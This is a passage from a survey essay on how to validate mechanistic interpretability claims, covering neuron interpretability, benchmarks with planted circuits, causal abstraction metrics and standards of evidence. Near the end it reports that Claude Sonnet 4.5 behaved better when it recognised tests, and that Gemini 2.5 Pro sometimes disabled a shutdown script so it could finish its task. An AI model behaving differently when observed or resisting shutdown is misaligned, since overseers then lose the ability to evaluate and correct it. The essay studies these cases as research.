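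In the Dallas example, such a failure would make a "Dallas" feature write both "Texas" and "Austin" directly, so the graph would show two parallel effects instead of a chain. Because the failure would only hide a real step, it gives no reason to doubt the intermediate step that Lindsey and colleagues found. But it does give a reason to doubt any graph in which a model appears to take no intermediate step.

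### Reading the neurons directly

All of these problems come from studying a second model. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that drew wide attention in October 2026, Cammarata argues that the second model is unnecessary. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, helped develop the case for superposition but now thinks that he and others misread the evidence.

Part of the argument concerns InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that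 each responded to unrelated things.

The essay gives preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90% of the cases examined had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. According to the essay, many neurons that seem to detect unrelated things first detected one thing and then came to detect others connected to it. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence.

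In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two studies used different models, tools and definitions of an interpretable neuron, so the large difference in their results doesn't show how much the networks themselves differ. Cammarata also says that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job.

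#### Other evidence about neurons

Independent work also supports studying neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported extensive interpretable structure in them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and used these neurons to trace circuits without a second model. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), Goodfire reported that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its loss by only 2.9%.

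Other results favor alternatives to neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found that their transcoders did substantially better on every measure they used than the original model's neurons with weak activations set to zero. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) studied AlexNet, another image classifier, and found that in most layers, removing the directions along which activations vary most did more damage than removing the neurons that vary most. But those directions by definition capture more variation than the same number of neurons, so some of the extra damage is to be expected.

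Critics have also said that the essay claims too much. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture significantly. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

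Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because they measure different things. A researcher might be able to say what activates 90% of a model's neurons but, for almost every answer the model gives, be unable to explain how those neurons together produce it. Knowing that one neuron responds to Dallas and another to Texas would not show that the first activates the second, or that either affects the answer.

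Using neurons removes one source of error, since they are parts of the model itself and can't match its activations by a different computation. But their labels still need testing. The result from Heap and colleagues suggests, as a control, giving the same audit to a network with random weights, where some neurons will probably also respond to particular words. As testingthewaters points out, the choice of texts matters too. A label that fits ordinary documents may fail on nonsense, on prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, or on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and those are the cases in which people most need to know what a model will do.

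## Testing the methods on systems whose workings are known

Cammarata can't check his labels against the right ones, because nobody knows what each neuron in Qwen3-32B does. Nearly every claim about a language model has this problem. But researchers can apply a method to a system that people built and fully understand, and see whether it finds what they already know.

### A microprocessor treated as a brain

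In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested methods from neuroscience on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out the connections between its 3,510 transistors, so a computer could simulate every one. Jonas and Kording treated the simulated chip as an animal with three behaviours: starting the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

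One experiment disabled transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, and tested whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

Some of the 186 transistors are needed to start Donkey Kong but not the other two games. No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game, though. Each belongs to some simple unit, such as an adder, that many programs use. Jonas and Kording therefore call the finding "grossly misleading", since a neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain might conclude that these were Donkey Kong transistors.

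Suppose a transistor matters only when an addition carries into the eighth binary digit. If Donkey Kong performs such an addition before its first frame and the other two games don't, the transistor will look specific to Donkey Kong. Space Invaders might need it a second later, and a fourth game might need it immediately. The experiment shows which transistors the three games need at startup, but not that this transistor handles carrying.

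Other standard methods did little better. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they knew that these transistors had no direct role in setting it. A statistical test of influence between regions correctly detected that the chip's registers affect its accumulator, which holds results, but for one game it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Jonas and Kording think removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat one operation, such as an addition, at every step.

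Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect these methods to work better on a brain than on a processor. A processor may be an unfair test, because a small team designed the 6502 in a few years, whereas brains evolved, and neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types and can take over from damaged ones. Jonas and Kording agree that we should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains. But they point out that many of these differences make the chip easier to study, since it has one type of transistor and no randomness, and the experimenter can change anything in it.

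A more important difference between the chip and a neural network seems to be that the chip runs any program it receives, so whatever is specific to Donkey Kong is in the game's code and not in the transistors. A trained network has no separate program. Its weights contain whatever it has learned about a task, so some of its parts could be specific to one task in a way that no transistor is specific to one game. The chip experiment shows that an ablation result can be true and still misleading, but not how often this happens in networks. In networks, unlike in the chip, backup heads can also hide the effect of an ablation.

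### Transformers with a planted circuit

Researchers build transformers with known circuits to test methods on something closer to a language model. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. The weights implement the program exactly, so a researcher can check whether a method recovers it.

However, compiled transformers look very unlike trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, note that most of their weights and activations are zero and that they have no superposition. A method could do well on them by exploiting these peculiarities. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained 86 new transformers to contain a chosen circuit, 85 of them based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the name circuit from GPT-2. The training combines three exercises:

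1. The network runs normally, and training rewards the correct output.
2. The researchers replace the state of a part inside the planted circuit with its state from another input. Training rewards the output that the program gives after the same swap.
3. They do the same to a part outside the circuit, and training rewards an output that stays correct for the original input.

An earlier method trained networks with only the first two exercises, so parts outside the planted circuit could still affect the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the planted circuit is a single unit, A. The network might compute A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = −x, then add all three. For x = 1, it outputs 5. Copying A from a run with x = 5 changes the output to 17, the correct value for x = 5, so the network passes the second exercise. But copying only B from that run gives 9 instead of 5, so B affects the output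 despite being outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues found many such parts in networks trained the earlier way and hardly any in their own.

Even so, the known answer is less certain than it sounds. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the planted circuit with average values, accuracy on 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. On two tasks with numerical outputs, it was 0% and 52.5%. The 0% is partly due to a strict standard that allowed the output to change by less than 0.05. Allowing a change of 0.25 raised accuracy to 84%. Setting single parts outside the circuit to zero also had large effects in some models. Gupta and colleagues say that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct. The effects could also arise because training allows outside parts to contribute a constant amount, which setting them to zero removes. In either case, someone who judged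 these circuits only by faithfulness might reject an answer that the researchers had built in.

#### How well methods find it

Gupta and colleagues scored how each method ranked the network's connections. The score is the probability that a random connection from the planted circuit ranks above a random connection from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

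ACDC removes a model's connections one at a time if the effect is small. On 16 of the models, it did significantly better than most of its rivals. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen score from edge attribution patching, a quick approximation based on gradients, about 91% of the time. Against a version that averages gradients at several points, ACDC's score would be higher only about 56% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. In earlier tests, which mainly used circuits that people had found by hand, ACDC was not clearly better or worse than a method called subnetwork probing, but it was clearly better on these models, whose circuits were known.

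This ranking may depend partly on how the researchers built the models. The models had unusually small gradients, possibly because training continued until they passed every swap test. Small gradients would put edge attribution patching at a disadvantage. ACDC instead relies on swaps, which these models were trained to handle exactly as the planted circuit predicts.

### A benchmark that mostly rewards fit

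*MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares many methods on the same tasks: choosing a name, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. Only one of its tests for finding circuits has a known answer. That test uses a small transformer that the researchers trained to contain a circuit for the name task, and it scores methods as Gupta and colleagues did.

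All the other circuit tests use ordinary language models whose circuits nobody knows, so they can only measure how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behavior. Each method proposes circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The main score is the area between the circuits' faithfulness and perfect faithfulness, so 0 is best. A method could still score about 0.01 if its circuits with under 1% of the connections reproduced nothing, because those circuits cover only a hundredth of the range.

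| Method | Known circuit (1 is best) | Fit on name task, GPT-2 (0 is best) | Fit on name task, Qwen-2.5 (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching, swapped values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Edge attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Refined version, gradients averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
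| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Exact patching had the best fit in GPT-2 but recovered the known circuit worse than a random ranking. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have done poorly because it is slow, and so was run on fewer examples, and because it tests each connection separately when several may matter together. Scores on the one small model with the known circuit are also noisy, since the three random rankings averaged 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5.

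A better comparison is between the two versions of edge attribution patching, one using average values and the other using swapped values. The average-value version recovered the known circuit slightly better but fitted GPT-2 much worse. The fit test also uses swapped values, and Mueller and colleagues expected it to favour methods that do the same. The recovery and fit scores come from different networks, so they don't prove that good fit is misleading in GPT-2. But they show that the method that fits one network best can be among the worst at finding a known circuit in another.

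#### Proposed variables

The other half of the benchmark tests whether methods can locate a variable in a model's activations, and none of its tasks has a known answer. For two-digit addition, the proposed variable is whether to carry a one. The model should carry in 17 + 25 but not in 30 + 47. If a method has found the variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

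The best method gave the predicted answers 65% of the time in Llama-3.1, which the researchers describe as faint signs of success, and 44% of the time in Gemma-2, which they describe as chance. They acknowledge that these models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a form that the methods can't detect. We therefore can't tell from a low score whether the method or the hypothesis is wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses separate paths for the last digit and the size of a sum, which suggests that a model can add without an obvious carry.

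High scores are ambiguous too. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), on a competition using the same benchmark, reports substantial improvements from methods with nonlinear functions or MLPs. These methods might be finding variables that simpler ones miss. But Sutter and colleagues had used flexible maps of this general kind to match algorithms to random networks, so the gains could also come from the maps doing more of the computation. The benchmark's private test for the name task uses new names, which guards against maps that memorise the old ones. Running the winning methods on an untrained network would be a stronger check.

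### Which scores recognise a false explanation

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested the scores themselves. They built ten simulated systems, including a compiled transformer, a gas of colliding particles and the 6502 chip. For each system, they wrote a correct higher-level explanation and then broke the match between the two, for example by reversing a rule in the explanation or adding noise to the system. A good score should give an error close to zero for the correct explanation and a clearly higher error when the match is broken.

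They tried over thirty scores. Those based on matching outputs, responses to changed inputs, or information that a probe can read from internal states did not reliably separate correct explanations from false ones. Scores based on causal abstraction did best overall. The most reliable was a new one called causal abstraction error, which is the average of

difference(explanation's prediction after an intervention, system's result after the matching intervention)

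It can intervene on several variables at once and compare intermediate values as well as final outputs. It also disturbs the parts that the explanation ignores, which should change nothing if those parts really are irrelevant.

Six smaller experiments used false explanations that are hard to detect from ordinary behaviour:

| What is wrong with the explanation | Interchange intervention accuracy | New score without disturbing ignored parts | Full new score |
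|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a hidden influence on the output | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Omits a backup path | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Gives the wrong intermediate value | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Treats a side effect as a cause | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Is wrong only about states that never normally occur | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Treats a cause as a side effect | Missed | Detected | Detected |

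In the example with the wrong intermediate value, the system computes m = 2x and then m + 3, but according to the explanation, it computes m = 3x and then ⅔m + 3. Both give 2x + 3. Copying m from a run with x = 5 gives 13 in both, so interchange intervention accuracy does not detect the error. Setting m directly to 6 does reveal it, giving 9 in the system and 7 in the explanation. But the explanation is wrong only about the scale of m. Multiplying the system's m by 1.5 makes the two match exactly, so failing to detect the error is no more serious than relabelling a gate in the XOR network.

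Omitting the backup path is a more serious mistake. The system outputs 1 if m is 1 or if exactly one of two other units, a and b, is 1. In ordinary use, a and b never differ, so the output always equals m. Only a test that changes just one of a and b can reveal the backup path.

#### Limits of the new score

Méloux and colleagues designed both the new score and the cases it passes, and they suggest blind evaluations for future versions. Most of the ten main systems have no ignored parts to disturb, so the evidence that disturbing them helps comes mainly from the two experiments built to require it. Disturbing ignored parts can also push a system into states that no input produces. In one experiment, this raised the error of the correct explanation and made it harder to distinguish from the false one. Using the score also requires someone to have already specified which parts stand for which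 variables, and the researchers say that the score can't by itself rule out a map contrived to pass.

How much testing an explanation needs depends on how rarely it fails. About 30 interventions were enough in most systems. In compiled transformers that rank the numbers in a list, the researchers tested an explanation that failed only when the first number was the smallest. The number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length of the list. By the same reasoning, an explanation that is wrong on one input in a thousand would need about 3,000 random tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, even in a small network.

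The results for the 6502 help explain why Jonas and Kording learned so little from it. Méloux and colleagues started with a correct description of what each instruction does and ran single instructions instead of whole games. Their score could then distinguish a working chip from one with a faulty digit in its accumulator. Checking a description of the chip was therefore feasible, but the neuroscience methods Jonas and Kording used had to find one first.

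### From built systems to trained ones

Gupta and colleagues regard their models as an easy case, and argue that a method that can't recover circuits there won't give faithful results in large language models. This is reasonable unless the failure comes from a peculiarity of the built models, such as their small gradients. Success is weaker evidence of how a method will perform on large models, since each built model is tiny and performs only one task.

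They also measured how realistic the models are. Compared with the compiled models, the planted models had weight distributions much closer to those of small transformers trained normally on the same tasks. When ACDC removed connections, the accuracy of planted and normally trained models also changed in similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.57 for compiled models. But networks can have similar weight distributions and still organise their computations differently.

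The effects of swapping parts suggest that GPT-2 small is organised quite differently from the model with the planted name circuit. In the planted version, swapping a typical part of the circuit changed 99% of the answers, and swapping parts outside it changed almost none. In GPT-2 small, swapping a part of the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found changed 2.8% of answers on average, compared with 0.9% for parts outside it, and some outside parts had larger effects than some inside. The planted circuit gives each step a whole layer, which may account for some of the gap. Still, a method that can find the planted circuit may not be able to detect the much smaller differences in GPT-2 small. Gupta and colleagues propose training future models to contain many circuits at once, which would make the test harder and the models more like the networks researchers want to explain.

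## Standards proposed for accepting a mechanistic claim

Researchers can't check a mechanistic claim about an ordinary language model against a known answer, so they need rules for deciding when the evidence is good enough. Several groups have recently proposed such rules. We can test each rule by asking which of the mistakes in the earlier cases it would have caught.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

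Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, grade claims with the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its three rungs are association (A and B occur together), intervention (changing A changes B) and counterfactual (for this particular input, changing A would have changed B). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher rung. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

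| Rung | Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal on the prompts tested | This is the refusal mechanism |
| Counterfactual | On one harmful prompt that the model answered, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked on this prompt | It would work on other prompts |

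Joshi and colleagues compared the methods and wording behind 186 claims in 50 papers. Readers could interpret roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence supported. For example, some researchers who had only patched activations wrote that a part of the model "encodes" something, or that they had found "the" circuit. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings. The count depends on how strictly one reads such wording.

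This rule would disallow inferring that a model uses an autoencoder feature just because the feature has been described well. But a claim can be on the same rung as its evidence and still be false. For example, in the three-unit network with a dormant unit, swapping the learned direction is an intervention, and it gives the predicted output every time. Joshi and colleagues therefore also ask researchers to say which other explanations their evidence can't distinguish from the one they propose.

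The gap between the top two rungs is probably smaller for neural networks than for people. A researcher can run the same prompt twice, once with a part removed, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient at the same moment. But deciding what else to hold fixed is difficult. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers from GPT-2, backup heads took over, so whether the name movers were necessary depends on whether the backup heads are held fixed.

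### From information to organisation

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates four questions that researchers often treat as one: whether information is present in a system, whether the system uses it, what role a part plays, and how the parts work together. The paper illustrates the differences with neuroscience.

Researchers can tell what kind of object a person is looking at from activity in much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. Some of the activity therefore carries information that the person does not use to categorise the object. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region immediately disrupts singing, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits, so its effect did not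 show what the region does.

The example of organisation comes from mice planning a movement. Activity on each side of the brain predicts which movement the mouse will make. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the planning period ended. These results suggest that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

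Among the earlier examples, probing a regression transformer for the least-squares weights answers only the first of these questions, and removing the key frequencies from a modular-addition network answers only the first two.

Hu and colleagues also want researchers to treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis. Separately trained autoencoders may learn different features that still occupy the same subspace, and the subspace is then the more stable finding.

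The proposal doesn't say how much evidence is enough for each question. Hu and colleagues suggest testing whether a network uses some information by changing that information and checking that later states or the output change as expected. The dormant pathway would pass that test, although comparing the swap with a swap of the whole state can reveal it.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in another paper called *Position*, want authors to write down what must be true for their conclusion to follow. They borrow the practice from econometrics, where a paper that claims a causal effect says which conditions allow its authors to infer that effect from the data. Their rules would require authors to:

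1. say in the abstract whether they are claiming a cause or only an association;
2. name the strategy that supports any causal claim;
3. list their assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
4. test each core assumption, show how the conclusions would change without it, or say what finding would count against it;
5. discuss what follows if the main assumptions fail.

One such assumption in activation patching is that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. A large patching effect can't confirm this, because a dormant pathway could produce the effect.

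Lin and Liu first audited ten papers, and one person coded all of them. None had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions, and three more did so to some extent.

Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no such section. But they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal one, so this result adds little to the first audit. The coders agreed on whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions for only 57% of the papers. Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, which implies that they would have agreed on about 42% of the papers by chance.

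Lin and Liu take the low agreement as further evidence that authors don't state their assumptions clearly. It could also mean that abstracts are too short to judge or that the coding rule was vague. The first audit has a similar weakness, since it records no test in the name-circuit paper that could have counted against the claim. But a paper can examine an assumption without having a section named after it, and Wang and colleagues had reported that their circuit failed the hardest completeness test.

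Disclosure helps most when an argument depends on an unstated premise. For example, writing down the premise that edits rarely succeed in the wrong place would prompt a researcher to try editing other places. Researchers can't disclose assumptions they haven't thought of, and Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might fill the new section with boilerplate.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

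*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods find plausible explanations even in random networks. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would report how much error remains in their best explanation, how uncertain they are about it, and whether other explanations do as well. They would also run the same analysis on alternative networks that lack the supposed mechanism and calculate

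p = (1 + number of alternatives that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of alternatives)

If a trained network outscores all of 20 random ones, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual cutoff of 0.05.

The paper tried this on probes. A probe on any layer of BERT, an older Google language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the probes identified parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the representations of the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers.

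A third experiment had a more positive result. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations on their names. This time, the alternatives kept the model's trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers after them, to test what those later layers contribute. Randomising everything would have tested only whether training made any difference. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so they had added something.

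Controls like these have already weakened claims about the similarity between in-context learning and gradient descent (Deutch and colleagues), descriptions of autoencoder features (Heap and colleagues) and flexible alignment maps (Sutter and colleagues). But such controls can't distinguish between two explanations that both fit a trained network better than a random one. For example, the matrix and coset accounts of group multiplication might both have passed. The paper describes such cases as the deeper problem. It also states that researchers could still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, as long as they report the choice.

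### Statistical certificates

A researcher who keeps running swaps and stops when the average looks good will tend to report too high a score. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives a way to calculate a range for the true average that remains valid no matter how often she checks the results or when she stops. She must first declare which inputs and interventions the average covers.

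Asiaee tested the method on circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small. The score measures how much of the model's preference for the right name returns when the researcher restores some heads to their values from the clean prompt:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 1 count as 1. For a circuit of 13 heads, 357 prompts were enough to certify with 95% confidence that average recovery was at least 95%. A simpler version of the method could not certify this with 2,000 prompts.

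But three name movers alone were also certified for at least 90%, after 110 prompts. Their clean values already contain the results of earlier steps, so the certificate doesn't mean that the three heads can do the task by themselves. Capping scores at 1 would also hide a learned swap with several times the normal effect.

The choice of interventions matters even more. Asiaee took a network that recognises handwritten digits and, in one layer, kept only the 256 of 512 units whose activations varied most. Asiaee then swapped activations between images in both the reduced and the original network. When each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 99% of the time, and 64 trials were enough to certify at least 90% agreement. At 50%, they agreed only 69% of the time. A researcher could estimate either figure very precisely and still not know which one matters.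 Asiaee says that the method makes the estimate of a score reliable but can't show that the score captures the right mechanism.

### Mappings and severe tests

Before the current debate, the philosophers of science David Kaplan and Carl Craver (2011) proposed a stricter standard for explanatory models in neuroscience. They require a model's variables to correspond to a mechanism's parts, activities or organisation, and the dependencies between the variables to correspond to causal relations between those parts. One of their examples is an equation that predicts when people moving two fingers in alternation will switch to moving them in unison. They say the equation describes the movement without explaining it, because nothing in it stands for a part of the nervous system.

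Matching outputs is never enough by this standard. The weight change that Dherin and colleagues derived for a prompt would also fail, since no part of the running network carries it out. But the standard leaves open which mappings are acceptable, and Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough map can match any algorithm to a network that solves the task. Compact proofs are stricter, because the guarantee they give weakens wherever an account departs from the weights.

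Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that explanations should be falsifiable, meaning that some possible result would refute them. The philosopher Deborah Mayo sets a stricter standard, the severe test, which Friedman and Duede (2026) describe in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* as one that a false claim would almost certainly fail. The grammar questions in BLiMP can refute the claim that a model follows sentence structure, but they are not a severe test of it, because a model using the leftmost-noun rule would also pass.

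In the formula for updating odds, a test is severe when a good fit would be very improbable if the claim were false. Mayo's standard therefore addresses the main weakness of arguments from good fit more directly than the other proposals do. The standard is hard to apply because researchers can misjudge how well a false claim would fit. Stander and colleagues' ReLU experiment looked like a severe test of the coset account until Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found the same kind of improvement in networks with no useful cosets.

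### Usefulness as a test

These standards mostly assume that researchers want a true account of the mechanism, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* describes scientific understanding as the field's main aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead propose judging interpretability by measured progress on useful tasks.

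The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring how sparse the features were and how well they reconstructed activations. Its members now say they learned little from these scores about what autoencoders were good for. They learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built on autoencoder features would cope better with new kinds of data. That prediction proved mostly false.

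Their main example of success involves Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the model's rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers derived a direction associated with this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They had only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

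This result is strong evidence that the intervention changes how Claude behaves. It is weaker evidence that Claude had been misbehaving less because it recognised the tests, since subtracting a direction can have side effects. Google DeepMind describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same size would be a useful control.

Another example used no internal evidence. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. This shows that clearer instructions solve the problem in this setting. But a model that gave some weight to continuing its work might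 also obey a firmer order, so the result alone doesn't show that confusion was the cause.

How much a useful result supports a claim therefore depends on what the claim is:

| Claim | Support from success on a useful task |
|---|---|
| The method works on this kind of task | Strong, if the researchers compared it with simpler methods |
| Changing this part changes the behaviour | Strong, for the inputs tested |
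| The model normally uses this part to produce the behaviour | Weak, since the change may override the usual mechanism |
| No other mechanism produces the behaviour | Almost none |
| The method will work on later models or in new situations | Depends on how closely the test resembles them |

The last claim matters most for safety, because the aim is usually to control models that don't exist yet. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only models that write "I should lie now", yet miss strategic deception. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on the test but fail elsewhere. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that even a useful benchmark needs a control and an estimate of uncertainty.

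Google DeepMind also counts a falsifiable prediction as a useful task, which narrows the disagreement. If a single direction in the activations controls refusal, for example, removing it should make a model answer harmful requests. Such a task can be a good test of a mechanistic claim, provided that rival accounts predict a different result.

### The case for full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work. It argues that knowing the mechanism can make it much easier to decide between hypotheses that are otherwise hard to tell apart, and that researchers are finding simpler and more rigorously tested circuits. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue on philosophical grounds that explaining a system piece by piece fails to show how it works as a whole, and that safety requires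 understanding the whole.

Another objection is that demanding early results discourages major discoveries. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be useful. Nanda and colleagues reply that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but that too many already do. They treat full reverse-engineering as one bet among several, not as useless. Neither argument changes what counts as evidence for a particular mechanism, because a researcher with good reasons to pursue full understanding can still describe the wrong circuit.

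### Beliefs and desires

Some claims about language models concern what they believe or want. Researchers often look for beliefs by training a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations. One such probe, trained only on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones, so it had not found a general representation of truth. Later probes have done better on negated statements.

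Friedman and Duede argue that even a probe that works everywhere would not show whether a model believes something or only accepts it. Philosophers use "accepting" to mean treating something as true for some purpose. A defence lawyer, for example, may accept during a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. A probe could find a state that means "treat this as true" in either case. But a belief should respond to evidence and stay the same across situations, while acceptance can change with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede therefore propose observing what a model does as the evidence, the stakes and the conversation vary.

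This is a good argument for testing models in many situations, but a weaker one for putting behaviour first. A researcher could also record the activations while varying the stakes, although Friedman and Duede think suitable data would be difficult to design. Behaviour can also have more than one explanation, and they acknowledge that a model may act differently when it detects a test. Sonnet 4.5's perfect score on Anthropic's tests was misleading for that reason, and changing its activations exposed a problem that the tests had missed.
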